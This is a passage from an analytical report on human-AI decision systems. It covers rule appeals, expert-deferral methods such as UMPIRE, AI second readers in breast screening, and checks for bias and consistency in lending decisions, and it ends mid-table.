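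Compulsory rules make most sense where the law leaves no choice, the relevant fact is easy to verify and exceptions are rare. An open bankruptcy may meet all three conditions, but a missed payment from ten years ago doesn't, so a default rule that allows departures with a short written reason would suit the missed payment better.

### Appeals against a rule

FRANK checks the user in four ways but has no similar check on the supervisor. The user can't appeal against a rule, and the perfect user in the COMPAS test couldn't report that a rule was wrong. The group check may show that a rule affects one group more than another, but it can't detect a rule that is equally wrong for everyone. BRIDGET, the later design by Mazzoni and colleagues, avoids the problem by having no supervisor's rules, but a bank therefore couldn't use it to enforce policy.

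Paid annotators often face the same lack of recourse. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of commercial data labelling, describes meetings in which the client's interpretation was passed down to the labellers without discussion. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94 percent of crowdworkers had done work that the client rejected or didn't pay for. Unclear instructions often cause these rejections, but workers have few ways to tell the client about the problem, so a client who hears no complaints may wrongly conclude that the rules are fine.

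Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so people can examine and dispute it. They also treat disagreement among annotators as a reason to check whether the guidelines are inadequate. A bank could apply this by counting how often each rule reverses a label that an officer proposed. If one rule reverses 2 percent of the labels it covers and another reverses 40 percent, the supervisor should review the second one first. The high figure doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, because officers may dislike a sound policy.

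Lenders' existing procedure for handling policy exceptions could serve as a starting point. In its guidance *Commercial Loan Administration*, the NCUA, the US regulator of credit unions, expects lenders to track, monitor and report exceptions to loan policy, and to report on the loan portfolio to senior management and the board. In a system like FRANK, an officer could request an exception while the rule's label stays in force, and someone other than the rule's author could decide on the request.

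*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a fuller version of this separation for people affected by AI-backed decisions. A company would have an internal appeal unit, structurally separate from the original decision-makers, and an outside body such as an ombudsman or regulator would hear further appeals. Reviewers would have guaranteed access to the records. People could also petition to amend a rule. The company would publish how appeals had changed its decisions and policies because, the paper warns, an organisation can gain trust from an appeals procedure that changes very little.

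The people bound by a rule can also help to write it. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which participants discuss concrete cases and vote on what should be allowed, then propose or revise a policy to match. Students in two university courses used it to write rules on generative AI. Compared with students who used a version without this structured use of cases, they reached greater consensus and their policies had more support. The courses adopted the policies after some refinement.

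Voting on cases helps separate two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the credit manager and the officers judge 20 old applications without looking at the missed-payment rule. If they agree on 18 but the rule gives a different answer on 10 of those, its wording is probably at fault. If they disagree on half the applications, they have different views on lending, and better wording won't resolve that. Students may find it easier than loan officers to contradict the person in charge, so a bank should keep the votes anonymous. It would also have to exclude from the vote anything the law has settled.

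Applicants also need a way to contest the rule, since they bear its consequences. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates two grounds for contesting a decision. A person can argue on normative grounds that the decision is wrong about the actual facts, as when a school punishes a student who didn't cheat, or on epistemic grounds that the available evidence doesn't support it. An applicant refused because of a missed payment could appeal on epistemic grounds by showing that the payment was years ago and that the rest of the file indicates low risk. A review that checks only whether the bank applied its rule correctly would reject this appeal, because the complaint is about the rule.

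Appeals are especially important for rules that refuse loans, because the bank can't observe whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Objections from officers and applicants may be the only sign of a mistake. Where the law allows, the bank could also approve a small random share of the applications that the rule would refuse but the officer supports, and compare their repayment rate with the rate the rule's author expected.

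## Deciding when to call in an expert

A supervisor's rule can settle foreseeable cases in advance, but files that nobody foresaw need the supervisor's own judgement, and senior experts are scarce. According to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, the UK needs almost 2,000 more clinical radiologists, a shortfall of 29 percent that may reach 39 percent by 2029.

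Learning to defer also passes selected cases to a person, but it usually trains on past cases whose correct labels are known. The system in *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) starts with just one expert-labelled example of each label, and after that it learns a correct label only by asking an expert.

### Three options and their prices

Jarrett and colleagues use the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as their example. A junior doctor labels each patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. An algorithm called the mediator then does one of three things:

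- **Accept:** the junior doctor's label becomes final, at no charge.
- **Intervene:** the model's label replaces it, at a small cost for making the doctor reconsider.
- **Request:** a senior doctor examines the patient and gives the final label, at a higher cost.

Penalties are measured in units of one wrong final label. A case is added to the training data only when the mediator requests an expert. If the mediator accepts or intervenes instead, it gets no feedback on whether the label was right.

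This has one clear advantage over skeptical learning. The model never trains on the junior doctor's labels, so it can't pick up that doctor's biases from them, though it will pick up the senior doctor's biases.

The simplest mediator is greedy, meaning that it picks whatever is cheapest for the current patient. It compares three expected costs:

accept = 1 − *p*(user's label)

intervene = 1 − *p*(model's label) + cost of intervening

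request = cost of the expert

Here *p* is the model's probability that a label is the one the expert would give. In the table, the penalty is 0.1 for intervening and 0.6 for calling in the expert.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* of the junior doctor's label | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| *p* of the model's label | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Cost of accepting | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cost of intervening | 0.55 | 0.65 |
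| Cost of requesting | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Greedy choice | Intervene | Request |

The model disagrees with the junior doctor about both patients, but only for Patient 1 is it confident enough to act alone.

### Setting the expert's price

Jarrett and colleagues give the expert's price as *m*/(*m* − 1) minus a small amount, where *m* is the number of possible labels, but the fraction is printed upside down. For three labels, the printed formula gives almost 1.5, so asking the expert would cost more than a certain mistake and the greedy mediator would never do it. The fraction should be (*m* − 1)/*m*, because the model's most probable label always has a probability of at least 1/*m* and so is wrong at most (*m* − 1)/*m* of the time. For three labels this is 0.67, which the experiments round down to one decimal place, giving the 0.6 in the table. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification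 with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015), which the paper cites for this range, also prices a refusal to answer as a fraction of the cost of a mistake.

Even a price of 0.6 is high, because ten expert opinions then cost as much as six wrong labels. Suppose a bad loan costs a bank 5,000 euros and half an hour of the credit manager's time costs 50. A price based on wages alone would be 0.01, and the manager would get almost every file. If the manager can read only 20 files a week, the bank should raise the price until the mediator refers about 20 a week, so that the price reflects the manager's limited time rather than salary.

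### Why the greedy mediator learns too slowly

The greedy rule would be the best rule if the model were already perfect or could no longer learn, but a new model is imperfect and can still learn. Suppose it gives "mildly impaired" a probability of 0.55 for a kind of patient who is really at risk of dementia, and the junior doctor makes the same mistake. Accepting that label has an expected loss of 0.45, which is less than 0.60, so the mediator doesn't ask the expert. The model therefore gains no data about such patients and repeats the mistake on the next one.

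The greedy rule also does not account for why the model is uncertain. Senior doctors may disagree about patients like this one, in which case another opinion would improve the model little. If the model has instead seen too few such patients (epistemic uncertainty), one answer could improve many later predictions.

Mediation resembles a bandit problem in that it involves balancing good decisions now against learning for later, but accepting and intervening reveal nothing, so trying them out just adds mistakes. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and tries each of them now and then. Standard bandit methods rely on every pull revealing something about that machine.

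Bandit methods that favour uncertain options do particularly badly. The mediator knows the exact penalty for a request and is unsure only about the other two options, so these methods would consult the expert even less often than the greedy rule does.

An easy fix is to follow the greedy rule but send a random 10 percent of cases to the expert. Each of these extra requests produces a correct label, but a routine patient is as likely to be sent as an unfamiliar one.

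### How UMPIRE discounts the expert

The method that Jarrett and colleagues propose, UMPIRE, keeps the greedy rule and lowers the expert's price when the answer would teach the model a lot. To estimate that, it draws many versions of the model that all fit the data so far and compares their predictions. If the versions contradict each other, the expert's answer will count against some of them. The measure of disagreement is

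*I* = H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction)

H is entropy, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the labels. It is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when all labels are equally likely. UMPIRE then calculates

discounted price = price × (1 − *g*(*I*) / *g*(ln *m*))

*g*(*v*) = e^(W((*v* − 1)/e) + 1) − 1

W(*x*) is the number *w* for which *w* × e^*w* equals *x*. The function *g* comes from a theorem that bounds how far the model's error rate can be expected to fall after one more expert answer. Dividing by the largest possible value of *g*, which is *g*(ln *m*), keeps the discount between 0 and 100 percent.

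For Patient 1, the probabilities are 0.35 for the junior doctor's label, 0.55 for the model's and 0.10 for the third. Each is an average over the versions, and different sets of versions could produce the same averages.

| | Versions agree | Versions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the versions | 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Second half of the versions | 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 |
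| *I* | 0 | 0.29 |
| Discount | 0% | 47% |
| Price of the expert | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Choice | Intervene at 0.55 | Request at 0.32 |

As the model learns, its versions converge, the discounts shrink and UMPIRE turns into the greedy rule.

The discount is better at ranking patients than at estimating how much the model would learn from each one. For three labels *g* can reach 1.8, although an error rate can't fall by more than 1, so the limit is loose. The discount also ignores how many patients are still to come, so a clinic that plans to replace the system next week would still call in experts to train it.

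### Results on six tasks

The researchers tested UMPIRE on artificial data, telescope signals, hand postures, a moon-landing game, Alzheimer's diagnoses and the grading of lung disease in people with cystic fibrosis. They ran every method ten times, with 2,000 cases per run, or 500 for the artificial data. A program simulated the user and gave a wrong label half the time. On all six tasks, UMPIRE's total cost came closest to that of an ideal mediator.

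The table shows average counts per run for the Alzheimer's data. An intervention is unnecessary if the ideal mediator would have accepted the label or asked the expert. A request is missed when the user and the model were both wrong and the mediator didn't ask the expert.

| Method | Wrong labels accepted | Unnecessary interventions | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 305 | 333 | 333 |
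| Thompson sampling, a bandit method | 275 | 603 | 379 |
| Greedy rule with 10% random requests | 220 | 284 | 265 |
| Random requests at UMPIRE's rate | 128 | 211 | 175 |
| UMPIRE | 90 | 130 | 125 |

The comparison with random requests at UMPIRE's rate is the most informative. The researchers tuned that method afterwards so that it consulted the expert as often as UMPIRE did and at similar points in the run. UMPIRE still accepted 38 fewer wrong labels, so its lead comes from choosing better cases to ask about.

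UMPIRE's lead over the greedy rule was smaller when the expert was cheap, because the greedy rule then triggers queries often enough. The lead also shrank when the expert's answers were noisier. A bank whose credit manager has time to spare may gain little from UMPIRE.

### What the simulated users leave out

In every test, including the additional ones, the simulated user was wrong at least half the time. Few doctors or loan officers are that unreliable, and the difference matters because neither the greedy rule nor UMPIRE accounts for how accurate the user is.

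Suppose the junior doctor is right about 90 percent of patients and the mistakes fall evenly on the other two labels. The doctor's choice is then strong evidence in itself. For Patient 1, the chance that the doctor's label is correct becomes

(0.35 × 0.90) / (0.35 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.91

The loss from accepting the label is 0.09 instead of 0.65, so the mediator should keep the label. As designed, the mediator would overrule a good doctor. A designer could estimate the doctor's accuracy from the patients the expert also saw, as long as the estimate accounts for those cases being harder than average.

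The cost of intervening is also correct only if the model's label becomes final. But Jarrett and colleagues describe an intervention in practice as a recommendation, and leave whether people follow it to later work. If the junior doctor followed only half of the recommendations, regardless of whether they were right, intervening on Patient 1 would cost 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.65. Asking the expert would then have the lower cost.

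The method also counts all mistakes equally, though missing a case of dementia may do more harm than a false alarm. It treats the expert's label as the truth, which is reasonable if the expert can run a definitive test, but a credit manager's opinion on whether a stranger will repay is just a more experienced guess.

### Arbitration in breast screening

In UK breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, arbiters settle the case, and some centres also send every recall to arbitration. When AI replaces the second reader, the arbiters do the job of the mediator's expert.

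In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two professional readers worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases as they would at work, though their decisions didn't affect the women's care.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
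| Human readings before arbitration | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The differences in recall and detection could be due to chance. The number of readings halved, but labour fell by less. If one arbitration takes as long as five readings, the work falls by about a third on these counts, although the paper puts the reduction at 40 percent. The work also shifts towards arbiters, and at some centres not every reader is qualified to arbitrate.

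A simulation had suggested a larger benefit from the AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied the same Google system on 115,973 women and simulated replacing one of the two readers with it. At services that arbitrate every recall, detection rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. In Warren and colleagues' study, real arbiters removed most of the AI's advantage. Among women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months, the human reader and the AI together flagged 65.4 percent before arbitration, and 49.2 percent were still flagged afterwards. For two human readers, the figures were 55.7 and 48.0 percent.

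A poorly set threshold can also send the arbiters too many cases. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently at two live services, it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women for recall, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. They had set the threshold using scans from years earlier. After about two weeks they adjusted it, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. A bank should track how many cases its model sends to the credit manager from the first day, because it can spot a problem there long before repayment data are available.

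*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on using AI as an extra check after both human readers during routine screening of 10,889 women in Scotland. Staff saw the AI's result only if it recommended recalling a woman they had already cleared, which happened 1,345 times. Arbiters reviewed these cases and recalled 55 of the women, finding 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. There were about 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer found, but 63 percent of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

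The extra reviews raised the number of recalls by 11.3 percent. The researchers calculated that the service could offset this by letting the AI replace the second reader whenever neither the AI nor the first reader flagged a case for recall. Recalls would then stay almost level, and human readings would fall by up to 31 percent. These estimates come from a simulation, so they can't show whether first readers would become less careful.

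*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study, suggests where expert time is best spent. Radiologists who were about to clear a suspicious scan saw an alert 2,233 times. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts shown. The consensus group that settles doubtful cases examined 8,032 scans that the AI had marked as normal and found 20 cancers, or one for every 402 scans. A mediator designed only for efficiency would have skipped those meetings and left 20 women undiagnosed.

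The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports interim results for 80,033 women, randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The recall rate was 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44.3 percent. The UK's trial, EDITH, is about to start recruiting. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

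### When the arbiter is wrong

The arbiters in the London study overruled the AI on 2,307 women who were healthy and on 93 who had cancer or would soon develop it. They spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall for each woman they wrongly cleared. That is a good record, but the 93 cases show how experts make mistakes.

In 80 of them, the cancer was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the true location in 84 cases. The AI had marked the right place in 44, though in 20 of those it had also marked harmless areas. In another 4, it had marked one of several tumours. In the remaining 36 it had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had a sensible reason to reject the AI's verdict even though it was correct.

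The arbiters could also look at earlier scans, which were available for three-quarters of the 93 women and which the AI doesn't use. A spot that hasn't changed in three years looks reassuring. The AI drew boxes on the image without a confidence score or a reason, so the arbiters had little information about why it had marked them. The researchers suggest showing how confident the AI is in each box and what kind of abnormality it has found, which would at least give the arbiters something to check.

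A mediator would make these mistakes worse because it trains on the expert's answers. It would record all 93 women as healthy and become less likely to flag similar scans. Its accuracy would appear to improve when measured against the arbiters' answers. Warren and colleagues found the mistakes only because they had more than three years of follow-up.

Experts can still misjudge a case that was rightly sent to them. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined Swiss cancers that had appeared between two screenings. Radiologists had discussed 26.1 percent of these women at a consensus conference after the previous screening, whereas they usually discuss about 10 percent of all cases. They still did not find the cancer, although some of the tumours may not have been visible yet.

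The expected loss from asking an expert also depends on how often the expert is wrong. If the senior doctor mislabels 10 percent of patients like Patient 2, asking has an expected loss of 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Accepting the junior doctor's label would be better, with an expected loss of 0.65.

One safeguard is to let the model object again after the expert has ruled. In the Scottish study, four of the 11 extra cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, and the arbiters found them on a second look. Another safeguard is a blind second opinion on a random sample of the arbitrated cases, as with an officer's disputed files. A bank needs that sample more than a hospital does. A woman whom the arbiters wrongly clear will eventually have symptoms or another scan, which can reveal the mistake, but a bank gets no such correction after refusing an applicant.

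### Resolving conflicts without an expert

Companies that pay for thousands of labels often can't afford an expert for each conflict. Sun, Kotek and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution*, describe an automatic procedure that Apple used on requests to a commercial personal assistant. They report that it reduced labelling error by as much as 20 to 30 percent compared with other common strategies.

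They also estimate accuracy without expert labels. Two independent rounds of annotators label the same requests, and the accuracy of one round is roughly the square root of the share of requests that got the same label twice. If the rounds agree on 81 percent, each is about 90 percent accurate. A company could use this estimate to decide whether its labels are poor enough to justify hiring an expert.

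The estimate assumes that each request has one correct label, that there are more than about ten possible labels, and that mistakes are random. Under those conditions, the same mistake seldom appears in both rounds, but it often does when the only labels are "approve" and "refuse". For example, two officers who are each right 75 percent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 62.5 percent of files, and the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 79 percent.

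Bias does more damage when both officers share it. If both apply the same stricter limit to women, they agree on all the applicants from A to F, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100 percent. Automatic resolution can't help D either, because the officers don't disagree about her file.

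## Checking decisions for inconsistency and bias

Checking decisions for consistency can entrench a bias. A model that has learned the officer's stricter limit for women accepts D's refusal and challenges the approval of the seventh applicant, which was a fair exception.

FRANK tries to prevent inconsistency and bias with one check on pairs of similar applicants and another on whole groups. Other researchers have replaced biased decisions with learned rules or warned people that the model may be biased.

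### How challenges can widen a gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have borderline applications that the model can tell apart only by sex. The officer approves 55 of the men and 45 of the women. The model predicts the more common label for each sex, which is "approve" for men and "refuse" for women. If both track records are 0.9, the doubt score in each disagreement is 0.55 × 0.9 − 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is above a threshold of 0.05. The model therefore challenges 45 refusals of men and 45 approvals of women. If the officer accepts half of these challenges, about 78 men and 22 women get loans, and the gap grows from 10 points to about 55.

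*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

Noise in the labels caused much of this growth. When the researchers trained the network on labels that were accurate except for 3 percent switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias towards "sad", it chose "sad" every time. An officer with a small bias who makes many careless mistakes could therefore produce a strongly biased model.

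The researchers then had new participants answer first, see the network's answer and decide whether to change their own, which is the same sequence as a challenge. Before working with the network, these participants had chosen "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While working with it, they chose "sad" in 56.3 percent of their first answers, rising to 61.4 percent in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same face, so they had picked up its bias. The bias did not grow in this way when participants saw other people's answers instead.

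Judging faces seen for half a second is very different from reading a loan file, but *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people almost exactly mirrored the racial preferences of a moderately biased system.

The simulations in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* give mixed evidence. One simulated user was absent-minded and gave the correct label 75 percent of the time. With plain skeptical learning on the Adult census data, the gap between the sexes was 0.11 when this user refused every challenge and 0.09 when the user accepted them at random. On the COMPAS court data, accepting at random widened the gap from 0.06 to 0.10. Because the user's mistakes were random, these tests can't show what happens with a biased officer.

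### The individual check

FRANK treats two cases as similar only if every recorded fact is the same apart from the sensitive attribute. If the user labels two similar cases differently, they must change either the new label or the old one.

A match also ends the checks on that case, so under the published design the model would not challenge the decision on applicant H after the officer had approved her to match C. It would do so only if the bank ran every check even after a match.

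The check enforces equal treatment, even if that means treating both applicants badly. Suppose the officer refuses a woman at 35 percent, and a man with the same finances applies a week later. The officer can satisfy the check by refusing him as well. FRANK's simulated users kept to the earlier label 80 percent of the time, so the first decision usually set the standard for later ones.

Exact matching also misses many similar pairs. A man with repayments at 35 percent and a woman with repayments at 36 percent don't count as a pair. Nor do a married man and a married woman if the file has a column that says "husband" or "wife", because they differ in a second fact. A bank could widen the definition, for example by ignoring differences of up to two points in repayments. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) points out that individual fairness depends on a measure of similarity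 fixed in advance, so somebody would have to choose and defend those margins.

### The group check

After every fixed number of cases, FRANK calculates a discrimination score:

discrimination score = share of men approved − share of women approved

If the bank has approved 60 of 100 men and 20 of 50 women, the score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The overall approval rate is 80 out of 150, or 53.3 percent. At that rate, about 53 men would have loans instead of 60, so 7 approvals have to move from men to women. The bank would then have approved 53 of 100 men and 27 of 50 women, for a score of 0.53 − 0.54 = −0.01.

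To choose the cases, FRANK ranks the approved men and the refused women by the model's prediction scores and shows the user those at the top of each list. It excludes cases that a supervisor's rule or the individual check has already settled. If the user relabels any of the cases shown, the model retrains from scratch. A relabelled man who already has his loan keeps it, but the model becomes more likely to predict "refuse" for similar men.

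The bank could also close the gap without moving approvals from men to women. Approving 10 more women would bring both rates to 60 percent. Among applicants A to F, correcting only D's label gives each sex two approvals out of three. If the officer also withdrew C's approval, the gap would reverse and C's correct label would become wrong.

The score covers one attribute with two values, so it can miss a gap between smaller groups. Suppose a bank approves 30 of 50 white men, 20 of 50 Black men, 20 of 50 white women and 30 of 50 Black women. The approval rate is 50 percent for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, but it is 40 percent for Black men and white women and 60 percent for the other two groups. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared ten methods for reducing bias in *ABCFair* and found consistently larger gaps when they measured combinations of attributes.

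### What each check achieved alone

Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia also ran each check with the others switched off. The table shows the results for the perfect user. A negative score means men were the disadvantaged group.

| Dataset | Check | Accuracy of final labels | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Adult | Individual | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Adult | Group | 0.84 | −0.02 |
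| COMPAS | None | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| COMPAS | Individual | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| COMPAS | Group | 0.75 | −0.06 |

The individual check removed every mismatched pair but barely changed the discrimination score. There were only 7 such pairs among 2,000 Adult records and 42 among 2,000 COMPAS records. Even a perfect user produced some, because two people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes, for instance when one defendant reoffends and the other doesn't. The check then makes the user give both people the same label, so one label is wrong.

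The group check nearly removed the gap on Adult, but 16 percent of the final labels, or about 320, no longer matched the records. Part of this mismatch arose because the researchers programmed the user to relabel the top quarter of both the approved men and the refused women. Relabelling equal numbers of each would have shifted the score by the same amount with at most 230 changes. On the third dataset, which covers promotions and had almost no gap between the sexes, the group check hardly affected the perfect user's accuracy.

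The group check sometimes improved the accuracy of less reliable users. On Adult, the absent-minded user's accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.78 while the score fell from 0.10 to 0.01, and the accuracy of a user who tossed a coin rose from 0.50 to 0.55. The model's ranking probably picked out some labels that were wrong anyway. On COMPAS, however, the absent-minded user's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

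### Accuracy against biased records

A fall in accuracy is a problem only if the records are right. Correcting D's label, for example, lowers agreement with the officer's original decisions but raises accuracy against the truth. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia caution that accuracy on very biased data doesn't necessarily mean the decisions are right. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false for the same reason.

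A set of records on 856 students makes it possible to test this, because it includes both whether each student passed and a person's guess at the result. Lenders and Calders collected the guesses in 2023 and, according to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), primed the annotators to be biased against male students.

Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses and scored them against both the guesses and the real results. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the real results. The methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the real results. *ProbLog4Fairness* found the same reversal when it compared its own method with others, as the weaker methods looked better when scored on the biased labels. The dataset is small and the bias was deliberate, so the size of the effect may be different at a bank.

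This argument only partly justifies the result on Adult, where the labels are incomes reported in a census and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the women. A woman relabelled as earning more than $50,000 probably doesn't earn that much. But FRANK's researchers use the dataset to imitate credit decisions, and a woman on a lower income may still be a good borrower. The fall to 0.84 therefore measures disagreement with past incomes, not how many lending decisions got worse.

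### When groups really differ

A gap in approval rates can also arise without any bias. Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 men and 20 of 50 women, and those 80 people are exactly the ones who would repay. The score is 0.20, although every decision is correct. Moving 7 approvals from men to women would roughly equalise the rates, but the bank would then refuse 7 men who would have repaid and lend to 7 women who can't repay, which would harm those women too.

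Now suppose 30 of the 50 women would repay. The score is still 0.20, even though the bank has refused 10 good borrowers, all of them women.

A measure called equal opportunity can distinguish the two situations because it compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval. In the first situation, the bank approves 100 percent of the good borrowers of each sex. In the second, it approves 100 percent of the good male borrowers and 67 percent of the good female ones. But to calculate these rates, the bank needs to know which refused applicants would have repaid, and it never finds out.

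Comparing default rates among borrowers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bank lends to everyone with a risk of default up to 10 percent. Half of its male borrowers have a risk of 2 percent and half 8 percent, while its female borrowers are split evenly between 6 and 8 percent. On average, 5 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women default, so an auditor might conclude that the bank is too lenient with women, even though it applied the same limit to everyone. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, therefore compares the returns on loans to each group. If the lender estimates risk accurately, average returns should be similar even where default rates differ.

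Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make the general case against equalising rates. They argue that a lender should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. An accurate estimate may need to include sex. In criminal justice, for example, women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime, so a score that ignores sex can overstate their risk. FRANK's individual check would flag a score that uses sex, because the check requires the same label for a man and a woman whose other facts match.

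This approach depends on good risk estimates, and biased labels distort those too. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that there is no easy solution when the only recorded outcomes are biased. They also warn that a bank could unfairly refuse minority applicants by basing risk on neighbourhood alone and ignoring income and credit history, even if its estimates matched the average default rate in each neighbourhood. They accept that different lending standards for different groups might sometimes be justified, for example to improve the distribution of wealth over time.

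Public opinion doesn't clearly favour equal rates either. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* found that people's judgements of fairness depended strongly on what they knew about differences between the groups.

A bank should therefore reread files when the discrimination score is high, before anyone relabels them. The refused women at the top of FRANK's list are a good place to start. The model has learned the officer's stricter limit, but it still ranks women with low repayments above women with high ones, so D would come before F.

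### Replacing decisions with learned rules

FRANK's group check needs the user's cooperation. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, describe a system that replaces some of a person's decisions without asking. It learns two sets of short rules, one for the favourable label and one for the unfavourable label. Each new case goes through up to three steps:

1. If the case meets a favourable rule, it gets the favourable label.
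2. Otherwise, if it meets an unfavourable rule, it gets the unfavourable label.
3. If no rule applies, the person's decision stands.

The system starts with the person's past decisions but no correct labels, and it can obtain a limited number of those, for instance from a panel of experts. It first finds combinations of up to three facts that occur together in at least 5 percent of past cases. It then assembles these combinations into rule sets, keeps the best sets, mixes them and makes random changes. During this process, it requests correct labels mostly for cases where its estimates vary most between resampled versions of the data.

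The system produces a choice of rule sets with different balances of error and bias, where bias means the gap in equal opportunity. On the Adult dataset, one rule set reduced that gap between men and women from 0.18 to 0.04, while the error rate rose from 0.16 to 0.17. Most of the benefit of obtaining correct labels came from the first 10 percent, and the rest added little. The system also did better than a standard method that randomly flips decisions until the groups match.

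FRANK and the learned rules measure different gaps, so FRANK's 16-point loss of accuracy cannot be compared directly with the learned rules' one-point loss. FRANK's perfect user approved everyone who deserved it, so the equal-opportunity gap was already zero and the group check could not reduce it.

One of the example rules shows a problem with this approach. It predicts a high income for people with at least ten years of education, an education level other than "some college" and the relationship status "wife". The rule helps married women but not single women, and it uses "wife" as a proxy for sex. A supervisor following FRANK's advice to keep sensitive attributes out of rules would have to reject it. The researchers kept the rules short so that people could read and approve them, and a bank should assign someone to do this.

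The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict income or reoffending and used its output in place of human decisions. Such a model makes the same mistake every time, which makes the mistake easier for a rule to correct. A loan officer who becomes stricter after a run of approvals would be harder to correct this way. The officer might also change behaviour after learning that software silently reverses some decisions.

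### Warning people about the model's bias

A gentler option is to tell people when the model is biased and let them adjust. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 non-experts in the United States, 12 from each combination of male or female and Black or white. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to a series of candidates under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both the recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias.

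The researchers built the candidates' profiles from COMPAS records. They used each criminal history in profiles of both races and both sexes, so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending. They added a photograph to make unconscious bias more likely to appear. The recommendations were right as often as they were wrong, and a random-number generator produced the charts, so any improvement couldn't come from good advice.

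For each participant, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for Black and white candidates and took the difference, ignoring its direction. They did the same for men and women. A decision counted as correct if the participant denied parole to someone who had reoffended or granted it to someone who hadn't.

| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
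| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |

Accuracy barely changed, but the gap by race fell by more than half. Seven of the ten fairness comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer. However, usability scores fell from 75.8 out of 100 when people worked alone to 65.2 with the charts.

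Another explanation is that the conditions involved different numbers of decisions. A participant working alone judged four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake about one race changed the gap by 25 percentage points. In the condition with charts there were 16 candidates of each race, so one extra mistake changed the gap by only about 6 points. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, chance differences couldn't cancel out in the average.

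The figures below were calculated for this report and are not from the paper. They assume that participants have no bias and are right 60 percent of the time about everyone.

| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
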